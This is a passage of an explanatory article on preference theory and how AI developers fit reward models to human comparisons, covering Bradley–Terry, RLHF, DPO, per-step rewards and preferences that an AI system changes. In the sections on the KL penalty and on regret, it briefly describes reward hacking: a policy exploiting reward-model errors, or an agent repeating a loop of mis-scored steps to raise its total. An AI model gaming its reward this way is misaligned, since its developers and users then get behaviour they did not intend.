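where the sum runs over the alternatives in S. Any other function w that fits the choices must satisfy w(A)/w(B) = v(A)/v(B), because both ratios equal the odds. It can therefore differ from v only by a constant factor.

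A scale with this property is a ratio scale, like length or weight. Tea can meaningfully have twice the value of coffee on this scale, unlike on von Neumann and Morgenstern's. This means only that Ana is twice as likely to choose tea as coffee, not that she enjoys it twice as much. The Bradley–Terry scores are the logarithms of Luce's values, so multiplying every value by the same constant adds a constant to every score.

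### The red bus and the blue bus

Luce's axiom fails when two alternatives are nearly the same. Bierlaire's *Nested logit* presents a standard example in which a car and a bus take equally long to reach work, and travellers care only about travel time. Half take the car and half take the bus, which is red. The bus company then adds a blue bus, identical apart from its colour. All three options now have the same score, so by Luce's formula each gets a third of the travellers. But nobody who preferred the car to a red bus has a reason to give it up for a blue one, so the car should keep its half and the buses should get a quarter each.

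No set of values can fix this. For half of the travellers to choose the car when there are two buses, the car's value must be twice that of each bus, but then two-thirds of them would choose the car when there is only one bus.

The problem also affects many models that do not use Luce's formula. McFadden (1976), in *Quantal Choice Analysis*, gives the example of a pony and two bicycles that differ only in colour. People choose the pony half the time, whether there is one bicycle or two. When there are two, they choose the pony more often than the first bicycle. Any model that gives each alternative a single average score and ignores similarity must therefore give the pony the higher score. It then predicts that the second bicycle will be chosen less often against the pony than against the first bicycle, but people choose it half the time against each. In 1972, Amos Tversky had already identified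 the general condition that such models impose.

### Random utility

Random utility models can avoid this mistake, because they describe the noise as well as the average scores. In these models, alternative X has a utility of

U(X) = V(X) + ε(X),

where V(X) is fixed and ε(X) is random, and the evaluator chooses the alternative with the highest total. Thurstone's model is one example, with normal noise.

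Luce's formula implicitly gives each bus its own independent noise, so a second bus provides a second chance of beating the car. But most of what puts someone off buses on a given morning, such as the crowds, applies to both colours. If the two buses always have almost the same utility, the car beats both whenever it beats one, so it is still chosen half the time. A nested logit model has a similar effect, since the grouped buses share part of their noise. McFadden's version for the pony lets tastes vary, so that some people prefer animals and others prefer machines. In 1976 he considered it impractical for more than four alternatives, because the probabilities were too hard to compute.

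Luce's formula results from one particular kind of noise. Suppose the noise terms are independent and follow the extreme-value distribution, also called the Gumbel distribution, in which the probability that ε is at most x is exp(−e^(−x)). Now convert each utility into a waiting time, T(X) = e^(−U(X)), so that the highest utility becomes the shortest wait. T(X) exceeds t exactly when U(X) is below −ln t, and the probability of this is exp(−t·e^(V(X))). The wait for a random event that occurs at an average rate of e^(V(X)), such as a call to a switchboard, has the same distribution. When several such events are possible, the probability that a particular one happens first is its share of the total rate. Therefore

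P(A from S) = e^(V(A)) / Σ e^(V(X)).

Economists call this the logit formula. It is Luce's formula with v(X) = e^(V(X)), and for two alternatives it is the Bradley–Terry model. *Discrete Choice Methods with Simulation* (2009) recounts that McFadden proved the converse in 1974. If the noise terms are independent and all have the same distribution, the logit formula requires that distribution to be extreme-value. Some AI researchers now treat the Bradley–Terry model as a special case in the same way. The reward model in *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) learns a distribution of scores for each response, and this distribution can have several peaks if annotators disagree.

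Choice probabilities depend only on differences in utility relative to the amount of noise. Adding 5 to every utility leaves the probabilities unchanged, and so does multiplying both the utilities and the noise by 10. A gap of 1 with ordinary noise and a gap of 10 with ten times as much noise therefore both give a probability of 0.73. Researchers usually fix the amount of noise by convention and report utilities in that unit.

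The convention matters for comparisons between people. If Ana chooses tea over coffee 73% of the time and Ben does so 95% of the time, the model gives her a gap of 1 and him a gap of 3. Ben may care more about the difference, or he may choose more carefully. The frequencies fit both explanations, which is one reason Alós-Ferrer and colleagues turned to response times. Someone who always chooses tea has no finite gap, because the Bradley–Terry formula never reaches a probability of 1. The model therefore cannot exactly represent a person who always follows an ordering.

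### Weak and strong stochastic transitivity

One can turn choice probabilities back into an ordering by letting A ≽ B mean that P(A, B) is at least one half. This relation is complete. It is transitive if the probabilities satisfy weak stochastic transitivity, which requires that

if P(A, B) ≥ ½ and P(B, C) ≥ ½, then P(A, C) ≥ ½.

Strong stochastic transitivity further requires that, under the same conditions, P(A, C) be no smaller than either P(A, B) or P(B, C).

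Suppose Ana chooses restaurant A over B 90% of the time, B over C 60% of the time, and A over C 70% of the time. These figures satisfy the weak condition, since 70% is more than half, but they violate the strong one, which would require her to choose A over C at least 90% of the time.

Ana's choices make sense if her opinion of C varies a great deal. Thurstone's model gives the three percentages above if A, B and C have scores of 2.5, 1.2 and 0, and her impressions of them are independent with standard deviations of 0.6, 0.8 and 4.7. She reliably sees that A is better than B, but she sometimes loves C and sometimes can't stand it, so she often chooses C over either of them.

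The strong condition holds in any model where the probability depends only on the gap between two scores and rises with it, such as the Bradley–Terry model and Thurstone's simplest version. This is because, if A scores above B and B above C, the gap between A and C is at least as large as either of the other two. When the noise differs between alternatives, Thurstone's model guarantees only the weak condition. The alternative with the higher score is still chosen at least half the time, but a larger gap need not mean a higher probability.

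| Model | Weak condition | Strong condition |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | always holds | always holds |
| Thurstone, equal and independent noise | always holds | always holds |
| Thurstone, unequal noise | always holds | can fail |
| Random utility in general | can fail | can fail |

Random utility models with other kinds of noise can violate even the weak condition. The student who meets her advisor three times a week has a transitive ranking each day, yet her choices form a cycle in which each option beats the next two-thirds of the time. The condition that Regenwetter and colleagues tested limits such cycles. If A beats B and B beats C 70% of the time each, A must beat C at least 40% of the time. C can then beat A at most 60% of the time, so no random utility model can produce a cycle in which each option beats the next 70% of the time.

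In the early 1970s, McFadden and Marcel Richter found a general test, for menus of any size, of whether a random utility model fits a set of choice probabilities. The test applies to every list of choices, each from a stated menu, with repetitions allowed. A list passes if the probabilities of its choices add up to no more than the largest number of those choices that one person with a fixed ranking could make. Some random utility model fits the data if and only if every list passes.

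### Three readings of a 70% preference

Suppose a record shows that tea was chosen over coffee in 70% of comparisons. If Ana made all the choices, she may always prefer tea but sometimes choose coffee by mistake, or her ranking may change, so that she prefers tea on 70% of days and coffee on the rest. The record may also combine the choices of many people with fixed preferences, 70% of whom prefer tea.

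Thurstone used his law for both individuals and groups. In *An Experimental Study of Nationality Preferences* (1928), he wrote that it applies ideally to one observer who judges each pair several hundred times. To apply it to a group whose members judge each pair once, he had to assume that impressions across the group follow a normal curve, which he considered safe unless prejudices split the group. Economists tend to interpret choice probabilities as describing a population, because each individual can then have a fixed utility function. McFadden points out that one person who draws a new utility function for every choice is formally equivalent to a population whose members have different, fixed utility functions.

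We cannot tell which reading is right from the pairwise frequencies, even if we have them for every pair. If tea, coffee and juice have Luce values of 7, 3 and 1, someone with fixed scores and fresh extreme-value noise in each choice will choose tea over coffee 70% of the time, coffee over juice 75%, and tea over juice 87.5%.

Suppose instead that Ana forms a new ranking each morning and follows it without error all day. She picks the top drink by Luce's formula, then picks the second from the remaining two in the same way. Statisticians call this the Plackett–Luce model. The ranking tea, coffee, juice has a probability of 7/11 × 3/4, or about 48%. Over many days, her choices produce the same three frequencies. So do the choices of a population in which each person has a permanent ranking and the share of people with each ranking equals its probability in the model.

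More detailed records could separate the three readings:

| Reading | One person asked about tea and coffee many times | One person asked about all three pairs on one day | How often serving tea instead of coffee gives people what they prefer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed ranking with errors | chooses tea 70% of the time | sometimes gives a cycle | always |
| A ranking that changes daily | chooses tea 70% of the time | never gives a cycle | on 70% of days |
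| A population with fixed rankings | always gives the same answer | never gives a cycle | for 70% of people |

With the values above, and new errors in each choice, the person with a fixed ranking would choose in a cycle on about 13% of days. The table of pairwise frequencies doesn't show how often cycles occur because it records each pair separately. Sales data often have the same limitation. In an example from the economists Chambers and Echenique, we know how many people bought Italian wine in one store and how many bought French cheese in another, but not whether anyone bought both.

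Even if the population reading is correct, the pairwise frequencies don't determine how many people hold each ranking. With frequencies of 70%, 75% and 87.5%, the share of people who rank tea first, coffee second and juice third could be anything from 45% to 57.5%. If half of a population ranks tea, coffee, juice and the other half ranks them in reverse, every pair splits evenly, as it would if everyone were indifferent and tossed a coin. The difference matters to anyone who wants to serve both halves, including a developer who pools comparisons from annotators with different tastes.

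### Context independence for random rankings

Luce's axiom is one way to require that probabilities do not depend on the rest of the menu. *Hierarchical Partial-Order Models for Ranking* (Li, Nicholls and colleagues, 2026) defines a weaker requirement for evaluators who rank whole menus with some randomness. The evaluator can rank only the items on a small menu, or rank every item in existence, and we then delete those not on the menu. Preferences are context-independent if, for every menu, the probability of each possible ranking is the same under both methods.

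In the Plackett–Luce model, an evaluator gives each item a score with extreme-value noise and ranks the items by score, so deleting some items does not affect the order of the others.

Sensible choices between the car and the buses are also context-independent, although they violate Luce's axiom. Suppose half the travellers rank the car first and half rank it last, with each half evenly divided over which bus they prefer. If we delete the blue bus from every ranking, the car is still first in half of them, as it would be if the travellers had ranked only the car and the red bus. But the odds of choosing the car over the red bus fall from 2:1 to 1:1. Any fixed mixture of rankings is context-independent, but Luce's axiom also requires the odds between two options to stay the same when other options are added or removed. Decoy effects violate both conditions, because no fixed mixture of rankings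 can produce them.

When an evaluator cannot rank some options against each other, the probability that she places one above another can also depend on which other options she is ranking. Li and colleagues consider an evaluator who has only a partial order but must report a complete ranking, and who picks one at random from those compatible with her partial order. Suppose Ana ranks nine teaching jobs by salary but cannot rank translating against any of them. Translating can then go in any of ten positions, so it comes above the best-paid teaching job in one ranking out of ten. If she ranks only translating and the best-paid teaching job, translating comes first half the time. An analyst who fitted scores to her full rankings would conclude that she strongly prefers the best-paid teaching job to translating, although she has no preference between them.

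Li and colleagues' models allow such gaps and share information between evaluators. They predicted rankings better than existing models on several real datasets, including comparisons of sounds by 46 listeners. This does not prove that the listeners' preferences had gaps, since, as Li and colleagues point out, a model with gaps can fit better just because it is simpler, even when the true ranking is complete.

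## Reward models fitted to human comparisons

AI developers use the Bradley–Terry formula to turn people's comparisons of chatbot responses into scores, then train a language model to produce responses that score highly. This method has all four parts of a preference. The responses are the alternatives, the prompt (the user's message) is the context, and the annotators, who may disagree with one another, are the evaluator. The scores represent the ordering, so response y to prompt x ranks at least as high as response z when its score r(x, y) is at least r(x, z).

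### From comparisons to a trained model

Developers start with a language model that has learned to predict text and imitate good answers. They collect pairs of responses to many prompts and ask annotators which response in each pair is better. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, give the example of a student who asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. The annotator prefers a response that suggests a polite apology with a new deadline to one that tells the student just to say they were busy.

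The developers then fit the reward model, which is usually a copy of the language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number. If an annotator preferred y to z, the loss for that comparison is

−ln σ(r(x, y) − r(x, z)),

where σ turns the gap between the scores into the Bradley–Terry probability that the annotator chooses y. The scores with the lowest total loss are therefore those that make the recorded choices most probable. The loss is 0.69 if the two responses have equal scores, 0.31 if the preferred one leads by 1, and 1.31 if it trails by 1.

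Finally, the developers train the language model itself, which they call the policy. They look for the policy with the highest average value of

r(x, y) − β ln(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)),

where π(y | x) is the probability that the policy gives response y to prompt x, and π₀(y | x) is the probability under the starting model. The second term is a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, and β sets its strength. Without a penalty, the policy could exploit the reward model's mistakes, and the best policy would always give the top-scoring response.

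With the penalty, the best policy multiplies each response's starting probability by e^(r/β), then rescales the results so they add up to 1. Suppose the starting model gives the polite advice 20% of the time and the curt advice 80%, and their scores are 2 and 1. With β = 1, the trained policy gives the polite advice 40% of the time. With β = 0.5 it does so 65% of the time, and with β = 0.1 almost always.

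Paul Christiano and colleagues introduced learning from human comparisons to modern AI in 2017. People compared short segments of an agent's behaviour rather than text. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) recounts how Long Ouyang and colleagues applied the method in 2022 to InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, and how it became the standard way to train chatbots.

### Folding the score into the policy

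In 2023 Rafael Rafailov and colleagues published direct preference optimisation (DPO), which does without a separate reward model. They took the formula for the best policy, π*, and solved it for the score:

r(x, y) = β ln(π*(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) + β ln Z(x),

where Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities for prompt x add up to 1. The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels when we subtract one response's score from another's. Developers can therefore put β ln(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) into the logistic loss in place of the score, and train the policy directly on the comparisons.

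In the email example with β = 1, the probability of the polite advice rises from 20% to 40%, and that of the curt advice falls from 80% to 60%. The logarithms of the ratios of new to old probability, calculated before rounding the percentages, are 0.70 and −0.30. Each is 1.30 below the original scores of 2 and 1, so the difference between them is still 1.

The two methods have the same solution in theory but can behave differently in practice. The older method scores new responses that the policy generates during training, whereas DPO learns from a fixed set of comparisons. If that set contains no examples of some good kind of response, DPO has no data showing that it is good. DPO can also overfit when annotators always agree, because the Bradley–Terry probability never reaches 1, so a larger gap between the two responses' implicit rewards always lowers the loss. A variant called identity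 preference optimisation avoids this by aiming for a fixed gap.

### Scores on different prompts

Comparisons between responses to the same prompt leave one number per prompt undetermined. Suppose a reward model scores responses to two prompts, and we add 10 to both scores for the first:

| Prompt | Response | Score | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| How do I answer my professor? | polite advice | 2 | 12 |
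| How do I answer my professor? | curt advice | 1 | 11 |
| What is the capital of the US? | Washington, DC | 5 | 5 |
| What is the capital of the US? | New York | 2 | 2 |

If annotators preferred the polite advice and the correct capital, the losses are 0.31 and 0.05 with either set of scores, because the gaps are 1 and 3 in both. But "Washington, DC" scores higher than the polite advice in the first set and lower in the second. A trained reward model will score both responses, but the comparisons do not determine which score should be higher. Zeng and colleagues note that the best-fitting scores become unique if we fix the score of a reference response. For chatbots, that means fixing the score of one response for each prompt.

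Adding a constant to every score for a prompt has no effect on training. Adding 10, for example, multiplies all the weights e^(r/β) by the same factor, which cancels when we rescale the probabilities to sum to 1. The constant also doesn't change which of two models has the higher average score, since both models answer the same prompts.

The constant in each prompt's scores matters to a developer who wants to know whether a response is good enough to send. A score of 5 might belong to an excellent answer to one prompt and a poor answer to another, so no single cut-off works. The reward model in *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* addresses this with extra labels that mark responses as good, normal or bad. The labels changed its average accuracy on four benchmarks by less than one percentage point, but such benchmarks mostly test rankings of responses to the same prompt,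 which the constants don't affect.

### Ordinal and cardinal feedback

Multiplying the scores for one prompt is more serious than adding to them, because it changes how much that prompt counts. If an annotator reports only which response is better, score gaps of 1 and 100 fit the answer equally well. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) argue in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that not knowing the size of the gap makes it impossible to choose reliably between models.

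In one example, model A avoids a dangerous error on a medical question, while model B has slightly better style on two other prompts. B wins two of the three comparisons. But if avoiding the error is worth 100 and each improvement in style is worth 0.2, A is better by 99.6.

Whitfill and Slocum distinguish preferences over responses to one prompt from preferences over whole models. Their account resembles Savage's theory of acts. A prompt corresponds to a state of the world, a response to an outcome, and a model to an act, which assigns a response (or a lottery over responses) to every prompt. They drop Savage's assumption that an outcome is worth the same in every state, since "Washington, DC" is a good answer to some prompts and useless for others. If the developer's preferences over models are complete, transitive, continuous and independent, then each response y to a prompt x can be given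 a score r(x, y) such that the developer ranks models by the sum over prompts of the average score of their responses.

Their proof that ordinal feedback is not enough uses two models that differ on two prompts. Model A is better on the first prompt and model B on the second. Two developers agree on the ranking of responses to every prompt, but one cares more about the first prompt and prefers A, while the other cares more about the second and prefers B. The developers' annotators only compare responses to the same prompt, so they would produce identical data. Any training method that uses only these data must choose the same model for both developers, so one of them gets the model they like less.

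Whitfill and Slocum argue that choice frequencies do not reliably show how strong preferences are, even though a Bradley–Terry gap grows with the share of annotators who choose the better response. Nearly everyone will choose a response without an obvious spelling mistake over one with it, and nearly everyone will choose sound medical advice over dangerous advice, so the frequencies are almost the same although the stakes are very different. Most datasets also contain only one comparison of each pair, which gives no frequency. Even with many comparisons, a Bradley–Terry gap would measure utility only relative to noise.

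Whitfill and Slocum propose asking annotators how much they would pay to replace one response with the other. They then fit the scores using squared error instead of the logistic loss, so that the difference between the two responses' scores is close to the stated amount. Five annotators priced more than 25,000 pairs and reported that this took about 6–10% longer per pair than choosing the preferred response.

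In the most direct test, the two models differed on only three prompts, so annotators could compare the models as wholes. Whitfill and Slocum trained a mixture of the two models on the annotators' prices or on their choices, then checked which model got more weight:

| | All 401 cases | The 48 cases where the methods disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on prices | favoured the preferred model in 90% | 92% |
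| Trained on choices | favoured the preferred model in 83% | 33% |

They also trained a 7-billion-parameter chatbot on the full dataset with each method. On held-out pairs, the version trained on prices favoured the response that annotators preferred in 52% of cases, and the version trained on choices did so in 51%, both only slightly above chance. When pairs were weighted by price, the figures were 57% and 53%. Training on choices did better on matters of style, by 67% to 56%, as one would expect if it gives more weight to small improvements.

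The annotators never paid the prices they gave, and the preference reversals that Lichtenstein and Slovic found are a reason to distrust such prices. The experiment with three prompts partly addresses this concern, since it compared prices with direct choices between models, and the prices matched those choices well. It does not show that prices would work as well across the thousands of prompts on which real models differ.

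### Asking which preference is stronger

Other developers have asked annotators to rate how much better one response is, then required a larger gap between the two scores for stronger preferences. The loss becomes −ln σ(r(x, y) − r(x, z) − m), where m is a margin that increases with the rating. Hugo Touvron and colleagues used such margins for Meta's Llama 2 in 2023. With m = 1, a gap of 1 has a loss of 0.69 instead of 0.31, so training pushes the scores apart more strongly. But annotators who agree on which response is better may use the rating scale differently.

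Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, replace the rating with another comparison. The annotator sees two pairs of responses, which may answer different prompts, and says in which pair the preference is stronger. If the preference for A over B is stronger than the preference for C over D, then

r(A) − r(B) > r(C) − r(D).

During training, the gap between C and D serves as the margin for A and B.

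Rearranging gives r(A) + r(D) > r(B) + r(C). If A and B answer one prompt and C and D another, the annotator has in effect judged a model that gives A and D to be better than one that gives B and C. Whitfill and Slocum's proof covers only comparisons within a single prompt, so it does not apply to these judgments, even though they are ordinal.

Chittepu and colleagues tested the idea on small Llama models, with labels derived from other language models' scores for responses. In their main experiment, one version of the method identified the better response about eight percentage points more often than the best alternative. Another version was less accurate but led to better responses. When a language model made the comparisons of strength directly, response quality improved but accuracy did not. The experiments used no human annotators, so it is unclear whether people can make such comparisons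 consistently.

### Rewards for each step

In reinforcement learning, developers usually give an AI agent, such as one that plays a game or controls a robot, a numerical reward after each action and train it to maximise the total, often discounting later rewards. Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, from 2004, is that all goals can be thought of as maximising an expected total of this kind. This raises the question of which preference orderings over trajectories a per-step reward can represent.

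Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, showed that some orderings have no such representation. An example with the same structure as theirs is a robot that serves a starter and a main course, each either fish or meat, to diners who want variety:

fish then meat ~ meat then fish ≻ fish then fish ~ meat then meat.

This is a weak ordering, represented by a utility function that assigns 1 to the varied meals and 0 to the others. But suppose the reward for each course depends only on which course it is and what the robot serves. Since fish then meat ranks above fish then fish, the reward for a meat main must exceed the reward for a fish main. Since meat then fish ranks above meat then meat, the reward for a fish main must exceed the reward for a meat main. No rewards satisfy both conditions, and discounting doesn't help, because it reduces both main-course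 rewards by the same factor.

The problem disappears if the reward for the main course can depend on the starter. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that reward machines, which keep a record of what has happened so far, can express orderings with this structure. Whether a reward per step is enough therefore depends on how much of the past each step's description includes.

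In a known, finite environment, one can check whether rewards assigned to each step can produce a given ordering of trajectories. Ranking one trajectory above another requires its total reward to be larger, which gives an inequality between two sums. The ordering can be produced exactly when some set of rewards satisfies all the inequalities. Abel and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that finds such rewards or shows that none exist. They also tested randomly chosen sets of acceptable behaviours in small environments, and in nearly every setting some of these sets had no suitable reward.

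In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) found a general condition for deriving rewards from preferences over lotteries whose prizes are histories, meaning sequences of observations and actions. If these preferences satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms, every history has a utility. The reward for a step can then be the change in utility it produces, but this reward may depend on everything that happened before.

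For a reward that depends only on the current step, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom. It requires that adding the same step t to the start of two histories multiply the difference in their utilities by a number γ(t) between 0 and 1. They prove that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if

u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h)

for every step t and history h. A computer has checked a version of the theorem in the proof language Lean. An earlier result in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) shows that a plain sum of rewards, without discounting, requires an additivity axiom on top of von Neumann and Morgenstern's.

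The fifth axiom allows an earlier step to shrink the difference between two continuations but never to reverse it. The diners violate the axiom because they prefer the meat main after a fish starter and the fish main after a meat starter.

The other four axioms also exclude some goals. Suppose a company wants its delivery robot to be as fast as possible, provided the average risk of an accident stays at or below 1%. It prefers a slow route with no risk to a fast route with a 2% risk. But if the robot stays in its depot, where there is no risk, on half of all days, the company prefers the fast route on the other days, because the average risk is then only 1%. This reversal violates independence. Bowling and colleagues conclude that such goals do not always fit their account of what a goal is, but someone who finds the company's policy reasonable could just as well conclude that the reward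 hypothesis is false. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes a similar point about completeness and continuity, since accepting the hypothesis means denying that any goals are incomparable or incommensurable.

### Comparisons as judgements of regret

Developers usually assume that annotators comparing segments of an agent's behaviour favour the segment with the higher total reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) doubt this assumption in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*. In the first segment of one of their examples, a car speeds towards a brick wall but has not yet hit it, so it has lost no reward. In the second, a car scrapes the wall as it escapes a crash and loses a little reward. The first segment has the higher total, but most people would probably prefer the second.

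Knox and colleagues propose that people judge how far the agent's decisions fall short of the best available ones, which they call regret. When actions have predictable results, the regret of a segment is

V(start) − (rewards in the segment + V(end)),

where V is the highest total reward obtainable from a given position onwards. Suppose an agent loses 1 point for every step it takes to reach a goal, and it starts five steps away. If it takes two steps towards the goal, its regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. If it takes two steps away, its regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. Both segments have a total reward of −2, so the usual assumption makes an annotator equally likely to choose either.

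The choice of assumption also affects what developers can learn from comparisons. Adding 2 points to the reward for every step makes each step earn 1 point instead of losing 1. Total rewards for segments of equal length all rise by the same amount, so the comparisons predicted from total reward stay the same, but the agent now does best by never reaching the goal. A constant that is harmless for a chatbot's responses to one prompt can therefore reverse an agent's aim when the agent controls how long a task lasts. Comparisons predicted from regret do change, because a step away from the goal counts as a mistake under the original rewards but not under the new ones.

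Another difference arises when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose a safe action earns 0, and a risky one is equally likely to win a prize or lose 10. Annotators who reliably favour higher rewards will rank winning above the safe result and the safe result above losing, whether the prize is 9 or 11, even though the risky action is worth taking only if the prize is 11. Annotators who judge decisions by their regret will favour the risky action when the prize is 11, even if it happens to lose. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons based on regret always provide enough information to identify the best policies.

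To see which assumption describes people better, they had Amazon Mechanical Turk workers compare segments from a delivery game. The agent earned 50 points for reaching its destination and lost 50 for running into a sheep. The regret model predicted the workers' comparisons better than the usual model, and the rewards learned with it tended to produce better policies.

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) shows that if annotators do judge regret, the "reward" that developers fit to their comparisons approximates the optimal advantage, which is 0 for the best action in each situation and negative for every other action. Training an agent to maximise the exact advantage would do no harm, because the agent can never beat a total of 0 and reaches it by always choosing the best action. But errors in the fitted scores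 can cause trouble. If the scores around some loop add up to more than 0, the agent can increase its total indefinitely by repeating the loop. In 75 of 1,080 simulated runs, using the scores as rewards gave a different result from choosing the highest-scoring action. In 73 of those 75, the sign of the best loop's total correctly predicted which method would do better.

This interpretation also makes better sense of how developers train chatbots. They usually train the policy to maximise the score of its next response, as if the conversation ended there, although a response can affect later turns. Ignoring those turns needs a justification if the score is a reward, but not if it is an advantage, which already includes the response's effect on the rest of the conversation. The training procedure is the same in both cases. Reading the score as regret would also fix the constant for each prompt,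 since the best possible response would always score 0. "Washington, DC" and perfect advice about the professor's email would then both get 0, so the scores would still not show which prompt matters more.

The evidence that annotators judge regret comes from the delivery game, and the 2023 experiments used simulated comparisons, so neither covers people who compare chatbot responses. Judging regret also requires annotators to recognise good decisions, which is harder in fields they do not know well. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either decisions or outcomes, and that their training and how the question is asked influence which they judge.

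## Whose ordering it is: persons, groups and annotator pools

An annotator may rank two segments one way when judging outcomes and the other way when judging decisions, so naming the person does not always settle which ordering a record describes. In the formula A ≽ᵢₖ B, i stands for a single evaluator, but a person can have several roles, weigh several considerations and change over the years, and a group may have no ordering at all.

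### Rankings that depend on position

Suppose Ana is judging a baking contest that her son has entered. As his mother she would rather he won, but as a judge she would rather the best cake won, whoever baked it. In the early 1980s Amartya Sen argued that a person's position can legitimately affect how she ranks outcomes, a view he called evaluator relativity.

The view also covers differences between people. Suppose Ben breaks a promise in one outcome, and two strangers each break one in another. An onlooker who cares about promises may prefer the first outcome, because fewer people break their word. Ben may prefer the second, because in the first he breaks his own promise. On Sen's view, each ranking can be right from the position of the person who makes it. Evaluator relativity concerns who ranks the outcomes, whereas Ben's reluctance to take the last mango depends on who chooses the fruit.

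Two people can rank outcomes differently because they are in different positions or because they have different tastes. If the onlooker had made Ben's promise, she might well rank the outcomes as he does, but swapping places with a tea drinker would not make a coffee drinker like tea. Sen later compared rankings that depend on position to the observation that the sun and the moon look about the same size from the earth, which holds for anyone who looks from there.

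Critics object that if each position has its own correct ranking, people in different positions can no longer disagree about which outcome is better. The objection matters for claims about impersonal betterness, but much less for preferences, because a preference already belongs to an evaluator. The practical lesson for preferences is to record the position along with the person, either by including it in the context k or by treating Ana-as-judge and Ana-as-mother as two evaluators.

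Annotators' choices depend partly on their instructions. The same annotator may choose a detailed answer about picking locks when asked which response is more helpful, and a refusal when asked which is less harmful. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) compares the design of a ballot to the way developers write such instructions, select the responses and set up the comparisons. If developers pool the answers without recording which question each one addressed, an annotator can appear to contradict herself.

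### Combining several considerations

Even in one role, a person may have several rankings to combine. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a client ranks designs for a new building separately by cost, sustainability, appearance and fire safety. Each ranking is a partial preference, and the client needs to combine them into a total preference to choose a design.

One method is to score each design on every aspect, multiply the scores by weights and add them up. This works only if the aspects are suitably independent, which they aren't if, for example, the client cares about appearance only when the building is expensive. Another method uses only the order of the designs on each aspect, but this can produce a cycle, as it does for the flat-hunter who prefers whichever flat is better on at least two of three criteria.

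In 1986 Ian Steedman and Ulrich Krause proved that no rule for combining rankings on separate aspects into an overall ranking can satisfy four plausible conditions and always give a complete and transitive result. Roughly, the rule must handle any set of aspect rankings, follow them when they all agree, compare two designs only by how each aspect ranks those two, and not let one aspect always decide. A client can therefore rank the designs consistently on every aspect and still have no acceptable rule for combining the rankings.

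Binder (2014), in *Plural identities and preference formation*, extended this work to partial rankings with gaps. Suppose Ana compares four jobs, A, B, C and D, both as a parent and as a musician:

| Point of view | Preferences | Other pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Parent | A ≻ B, C ≻ D | unranked |
| Musician | B ≻ C, D ≻ A | unranked |

The person's two points of view never conflict directly, because no pair is ranked from both. But if her total preference follows whichever point of view ranks a given pair, which seems reasonable, it forms the cycle A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ D ≻ A.

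Binder avoids such cycles by requiring the points of view to be consistent in one respect. If one of them ranks X above Y, and the same one or another ranks Y above Z, then at least one must rank X above Z. Ana's two points of view fail this condition, since neither ranks A above C. When the condition holds, a person can rank X above Y whenever some point of view does and none ranks Y above X. This total preference is transitive. Suppose it puts X above Y and Y above Z. By the condition, some point of view ranks X above Z. None can rank Z above X, because some point of view ranks X above Y, and the condition would then require one to rank Z above Y. The rule excludes that, since the total preference puts Y above Z only if no point of view ranks Z above Y.

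In 1985 the philosopher Susan Hurley objected to applying voting theorems to how one person combines partial rankings. A voting rule has to cope with many possible sets of rankings, because voters can change their minds about the same candidates. But a person's ranking of flats by light cannot change unless the flats do. A person may therefore not need a rule that handles every combination of partial rankings.

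People can also often say how much of one thing is worth giving up for another, such as £50 a month in rent for a commute ten minutes shorter. This information goes beyond the order of the flats on each criterion, so the theorem does not apply to someone who uses it. But people may not have this information before they decide. The Stanford Encyclopedia quotes Robert Nozick's view that people assign weights to their reasons while deciding. If so, their partial preferences do not determine their total preference until they have made up their minds.

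### Preferences that an AI system changes

Someone who settles on these weights one year may settle on different ones the next. Sometimes only her beliefs have changed. If Ana ranks a job lower after learning that it involves night shifts, she would probably have ranked it lower earlier had she known. If she has instead come to care less about music, her earlier and later rankings really conflict.

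Such conflicts are harder to resolve when the system meant to satisfy her preferences also changes them. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue that AI systems inevitably influence what people want. Some of their evidence is indirect, including two Facebook experiments that did not measure preferences between alternatives. In one, with 689,003 users, altering the posts in people's feeds changed the emotions they expressed. In the other, people who gave up Facebook before the 2018 American elections became less polarised and reported greater well-being.

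Suppose a music app can play jazz, play pop or stay silent. Ana now ranks jazz first, silence second and pop third, but a year of pop would reverse her ranking:

| What the app does for a year | Ana's ranking at the start | Ana's ranking at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Plays jazz | jazz ≻ silence ≻ pop | jazz ≻ silence ≻ pop |
| Plays pop | jazz ≻ silence ≻ pop | pop ≻ silence ≻ jazz |
| Stays silent | jazz ≻ silence ≻ pop | jazz ≻ silence ≻ pop |

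Kanwal and Tran draw on work by Micah Carroll and colleagues, who found that existing training methods implicitly favour a person's preferences at different times. Learning from demonstrations favours her early preferences, in this case for jazz. Training on human feedback favours her preferences after she has used the system, which could be for pop. Systems that maximise engagement follow whatever holds her attention at the time.

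Carroll and colleagues also considered a cautious criterion, under which a system may do only what is at least as good as inaction by every ranking the person might have. Playing pop is worse than silence by Ana's present ranking, and playing jazz is worse than silence by the ranking she would have after a year of pop, so the app may play neither. Kanwal and Tran conclude that under this criterion a system would often do nothing, which is safe but defeats the purpose of having the app.

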